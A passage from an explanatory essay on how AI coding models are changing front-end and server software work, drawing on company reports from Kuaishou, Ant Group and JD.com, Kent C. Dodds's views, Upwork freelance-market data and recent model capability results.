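Suppose a company wants to turn the bill-splitting app into a product, and the work takes 100 hours. Writing the front end takes 40 of them. The rest goes into deciding what to build, writing the server code, connecting a payment service, testing, and fixing problems after the launch. If a model writes the front end ten times as fast, those 40 hours shrink to 4 and the total falls to 64. In general, if a task makes up a share f of the work and becomes s times as fast, the remaining share of the total time is

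1 − f + f/s.

With f = 0.4, the total cannot fall below 60 hours, even if the model scores perfectly on front-end benchmarks and writes the front end instantly. Getting below 60 hours would require models to take over some of the other work, which they have begun to do, or people to spend less time on it.

Engineers at large companies also say that faster coding by individuals has not shortened delivery times to the same degree. ITBear reported this in its account of a meeting on 5 December 2026, where engineers from the video company Kuaishou, the payments company Ant Group and the online retailer JD.com discussed how they use AI for web and mobile interfaces.

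Kuaishou has nevertheless automated a lot of its cross-platform work. An engineer builds a feature for one platform during the day, and AI writes the versions for two other platforms overnight. The AI then goes through the same steps on two real phones, compares screenshots, layouts and logs, and fixes any differences. The engineer reviews the evidence the next morning. With this method, 63% of feature requests are ready for testing within half a day. The method probably works so well because the engineer's own version shows the AI exactly what the feature should do.

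At Ant Group, AI agents that the company calls "digital employees" handle about 30% of the feature requests in several business areas and write more than a million lines of code a month. Neither figure measures the agents' share of the work. A person may have clarified a request before the agent took it and reviewed the result afterwards. Lines of code are an even worse measure, because a model that copies a rule into four places writes more lines than one that writes it once.

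Another Kuaishou team came closer to measuring labour when it moved advertising features from Android and iOS to HarmonyOS, Huawei's operating system. The AI kept leaving out functions or copying unnecessary code, so the team had AI describe how the existing versions worked, and people checked the descriptions. The share of core features that matched rose from 28% to 84%, and the work needed half as many people. These are the company's own figures, for a task where two finished versions already existed.

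Kent C. Dodds, creator of the React course Epic React, says that generating a page is only one step in making a product. In an interview that Sina published as *“前端已死”说早了！* (2026) ("It's too early to say that front end is dead"), the interviewer described a food-ordering app that froze before he could order, and asked why apps had not improved now that code was so quick to write. Dodds answered that someone still has to make sure a user can get through the whole process. He suggested having an agent place an order before each release, and cancelling the release if the order fails.

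Dodds calls this wider job "product engineering", connecting what a user should be able to do with how the software does it. His own suggestion weakens part of the argument, because an agent would carry out the test. People would still have to decide which processes matter and what should happen in cases such as a failed payment. Dodds also teaches programming, so he has a stake in there being more to learn.

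Dodds also points out that AI creates work. If an old project is full of outdated code, an agent will imitate it, and a second agent reviewing the results will have to correct the same faults repeatedly. He recommends first giving the agent reliable components, clear error handling and working tests.

Finished pages can also fail in ways that benchmarks barely measure. Zhong Yi, who leads a delivery team at Kuaishou, said that a page can run and closely resemble the design but still be undeliverable because an outline or overlay breaks the company's design rules. He thinks engineers now have to join earlier, when a team decides what problem to solve, and remain responsible for the result.

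### What has happened to paid web work

Freelance marketplaces should show early effects, because a client who no longer needs a freelancer just stops posting jobs. Huxiu's *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026), an article on a Chinese business news site, reports that Upwork's managers acknowledged in early 2026 that AI had clearly reduced activity on contracts of $500 or less. The article lists simple website changes among the typical jobs of this size.

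Many people now seem to do such jobs themselves. OpenAI analysed more than 800,000 work-related ChatGPT messages, and 43.5% of the questions specific to a profession concerned a profession other than the user's own. The Decoder's *OpenAI says more workers are using ChatGPT to do other people's jobs* gives website troubleshooting as an example. Without ChatGPT, some of these users would have hired someone and others would have left the problem alone, so the figure does not measure how much paid work disappeared.

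Beginners appear to be losing the most work. Huxiu reports that entry-level postings on Upwork fell by 29.3% in the first half of 2026, while all postings fell by 19.1%. The entry-level share of postings therefore shrank by about an eighth. The overall decline also affected other freelancers and may have causes besides AI. The data company Vollna found declines in 11 of 12 categories in 2025, including 27% in IT and networking. That figure excludes web development, which Upwork counts separately.

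A longer study by UCLA researchers Siddiq and Zhang found a smaller effect. They followed 49,610 Upwork freelancers and about 2.26 million contracts from January 2021 to March 2026. According to SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026), demand in the categories most exposed to language models fell by about 7% after ChatGPT appeared. Education, work history and ratings also became worse predictors of who got hired, while hourly rate became a better one. If this holds for web work, experienced developers will find it harder to charge more than beginners with the same tools, at least for simple pages.

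Upwork's own account is more positive. In February, Upwork (2026) reported that demand for full-stack development, which covers both front end and back end, had stayed strong, but it published no growth rate. The three fastest-growing skills in coding and web development were connecting AI to other software (up 178%), building chatbots (71%) and writing firmware, the built-in software of devices (14%), so ordinary web skills must have grown by less than 14%, if at all.

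The gains and losses from AI may fall on different kinds of work. *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study by OpenAI and Upwork, found that AI-related projects had larger budgets and involved more hours. Upwork had reported in July that earnings rose 45% for freelancers who did more complex work with AI, while pay per contract fell 13% for simpler work such as generating images and text. So a client might ask ChatGPT to change the colour of a button but still hire someone to connect a shop to its stock system. Both companies benefit if people believe that AI makes workers more valuable, and neither result is specific to front ends.

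Companies may also be slow to hand over work that a model can do. Upwork's chief executive, Hayden Brown, said in *Upwork’s CEO on the AI agents that try to hire human workers* (Edgecliffe-Johnson, 2026) that few businesses want to vibe-code something as critical as their website. She runs a company that sells human labour, but her reason is plausible, because a shop that loses a day's orders to a fault cannot recover the money from a model.

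Surveys and usage data also suggest a delay. The Stanford economist Nick Bloom and his colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 executives, and most firms reported little measurable effect from AI. Anthropic compares the tasks that language models could in theory help with, which make up 94% of those in computer and mathematical jobs, with the tasks for which people actually use Claude. The two differ enough that ability alone is a poor predictor of use. Firms may still hand over more work as they gain experience.

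### Which front-end jobs remain

Some practitioners think the models can already do an engineer's whole job. The newsletter Latent Space used more than 20 billion tokens of GPT-6 Astra on practical tasks before the model's release in September 2026. It concluded that the model belongs to a new class of "fully capable AI Engineers".

Ethan Mollick tried Claude Fable 5.2 before its launch in November. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, published in his newsletter One Useful Thing, he calls it almost as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer. He adds that most jobs involve more than using a computer, and that the model is still well behind people in parts of many tasks.

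People who expect front-end jobs to disappear and people who expect them to change disagree less about the code than about how many people the remaining work needs. If a company employs five people to write pages and one to decide what the pages should do, automating the writing could eliminate most of those jobs even though a person still makes the decisions. But if pages become much cheaper, companies may order many more of them, and each needs someone to decide what it should do and answer for it.

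In one Ant Group business, a single engineer now uses AI to maintain a feature's code on three platforms, where specialists used to handle one platform each. The business handles about 80 to 90% of its feature requests this way. The engineer has to understand the feature, know how the platforms differ, and judge whether the AI's work is right. The job of writing code for a single platform has largely disappeared, but the company did not say how many people it needs now.

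The shrinking supply of small jobs could also make it harder to learn the remaining work. Dodds argues that beginners become senior engineers by working on senior engineers' problems, not by typing syntax often enough, and he advises them to practise with AI switched on. That is good advice for someone who already has a job, but a freelancer who used to start with $200 websites needs a client willing to trust a beginner with something harder.

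Dodds also expects people to keep wanting interfaces, even if agents operate much of the software. Asking an agent may be the easiest way to look something up, but a person in a hurry would rather press a stop button than tell an agent to stop the process. In the bill-splitting app, Ana might tell an agent to enter the dinner but still want to see the list of debts before she pays anyone.

### Whether server and infrastructure work will follow

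Models already do large software jobs outside the front end, so readers don't have to infer that ability from how well models build web pages. According to Anthropic, Claude Fable 5 changed code throughout a 50-million-line project at the payments company Stripe in one day, a job that would have taken a team more than two months by hand. The project is in Ruby, a language that companies use mainly on servers.

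In November 2026, an Anthropic engineer gave Claude Fable 5.2 an empty folder and asked it to design an operating system. The model coordinated more than 1,000 other agents for eight days, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. The resulting system starts on a laptop and has its own drivers, file storage, windows and login screen.

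General coding scores have risen together with front-end scores. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 69.9% on FrontierSWE v2, a test of coding agents, compared with 56.3% for Claude Fable 5.1. It also beat Fable 5.1 on Arena's front-end board and on Vibe Code Bench. The order of models on Arena's front-end board is nearly the same as on its index of general coding work. Finding the right file, running commands and tracing errors are useful in any kind of programming, so improvements in these skills should carry over to other software work, while a better eye for layout helps little with tasks such as database work.

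The difficulty of checking software varies more than the difficulty of writing it. In a migration like Stripe's, engineers can compare the new code's behaviour with the old code's, and anyone can see whether an operating system starts. Much other server work has no such test. An access rule that lets Dana read Ana's expenses produces no error message, and a server that works for three friends may fail when 10,000 people settle their debts on the same evening. Connections to outside services add risks, and pass rates on Vibe Code Bench dropped sharply for apps that needed email and payments.

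Missing context also makes old systems harder than new ones. Hui Lisheng, an engineer at JD.com, said that AI coding easily produces results in new projects, but that in old ones the model lacks the business rules and constraints behind the code. His team is turning requirements, designs and existing code into a searchable knowledge base, and anything the AI cannot confirm has to be marked as uncertain. Most front-end benchmarks start from an empty project, so their scores are little guide to how well a model would do this kind of work.

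Mistakes on a server can also be harder to undo. Ana's team can replace a faulty page with the old one within minutes. But if a model changes the database to add francs and overwrites the amounts of old expenses, restoring the old page won't correct the debts it shows. The team will have to restore a backup and re-enter everything people have added since. A company may therefore reasonably let an agent publish page changes long before it lets one change the database without asking.
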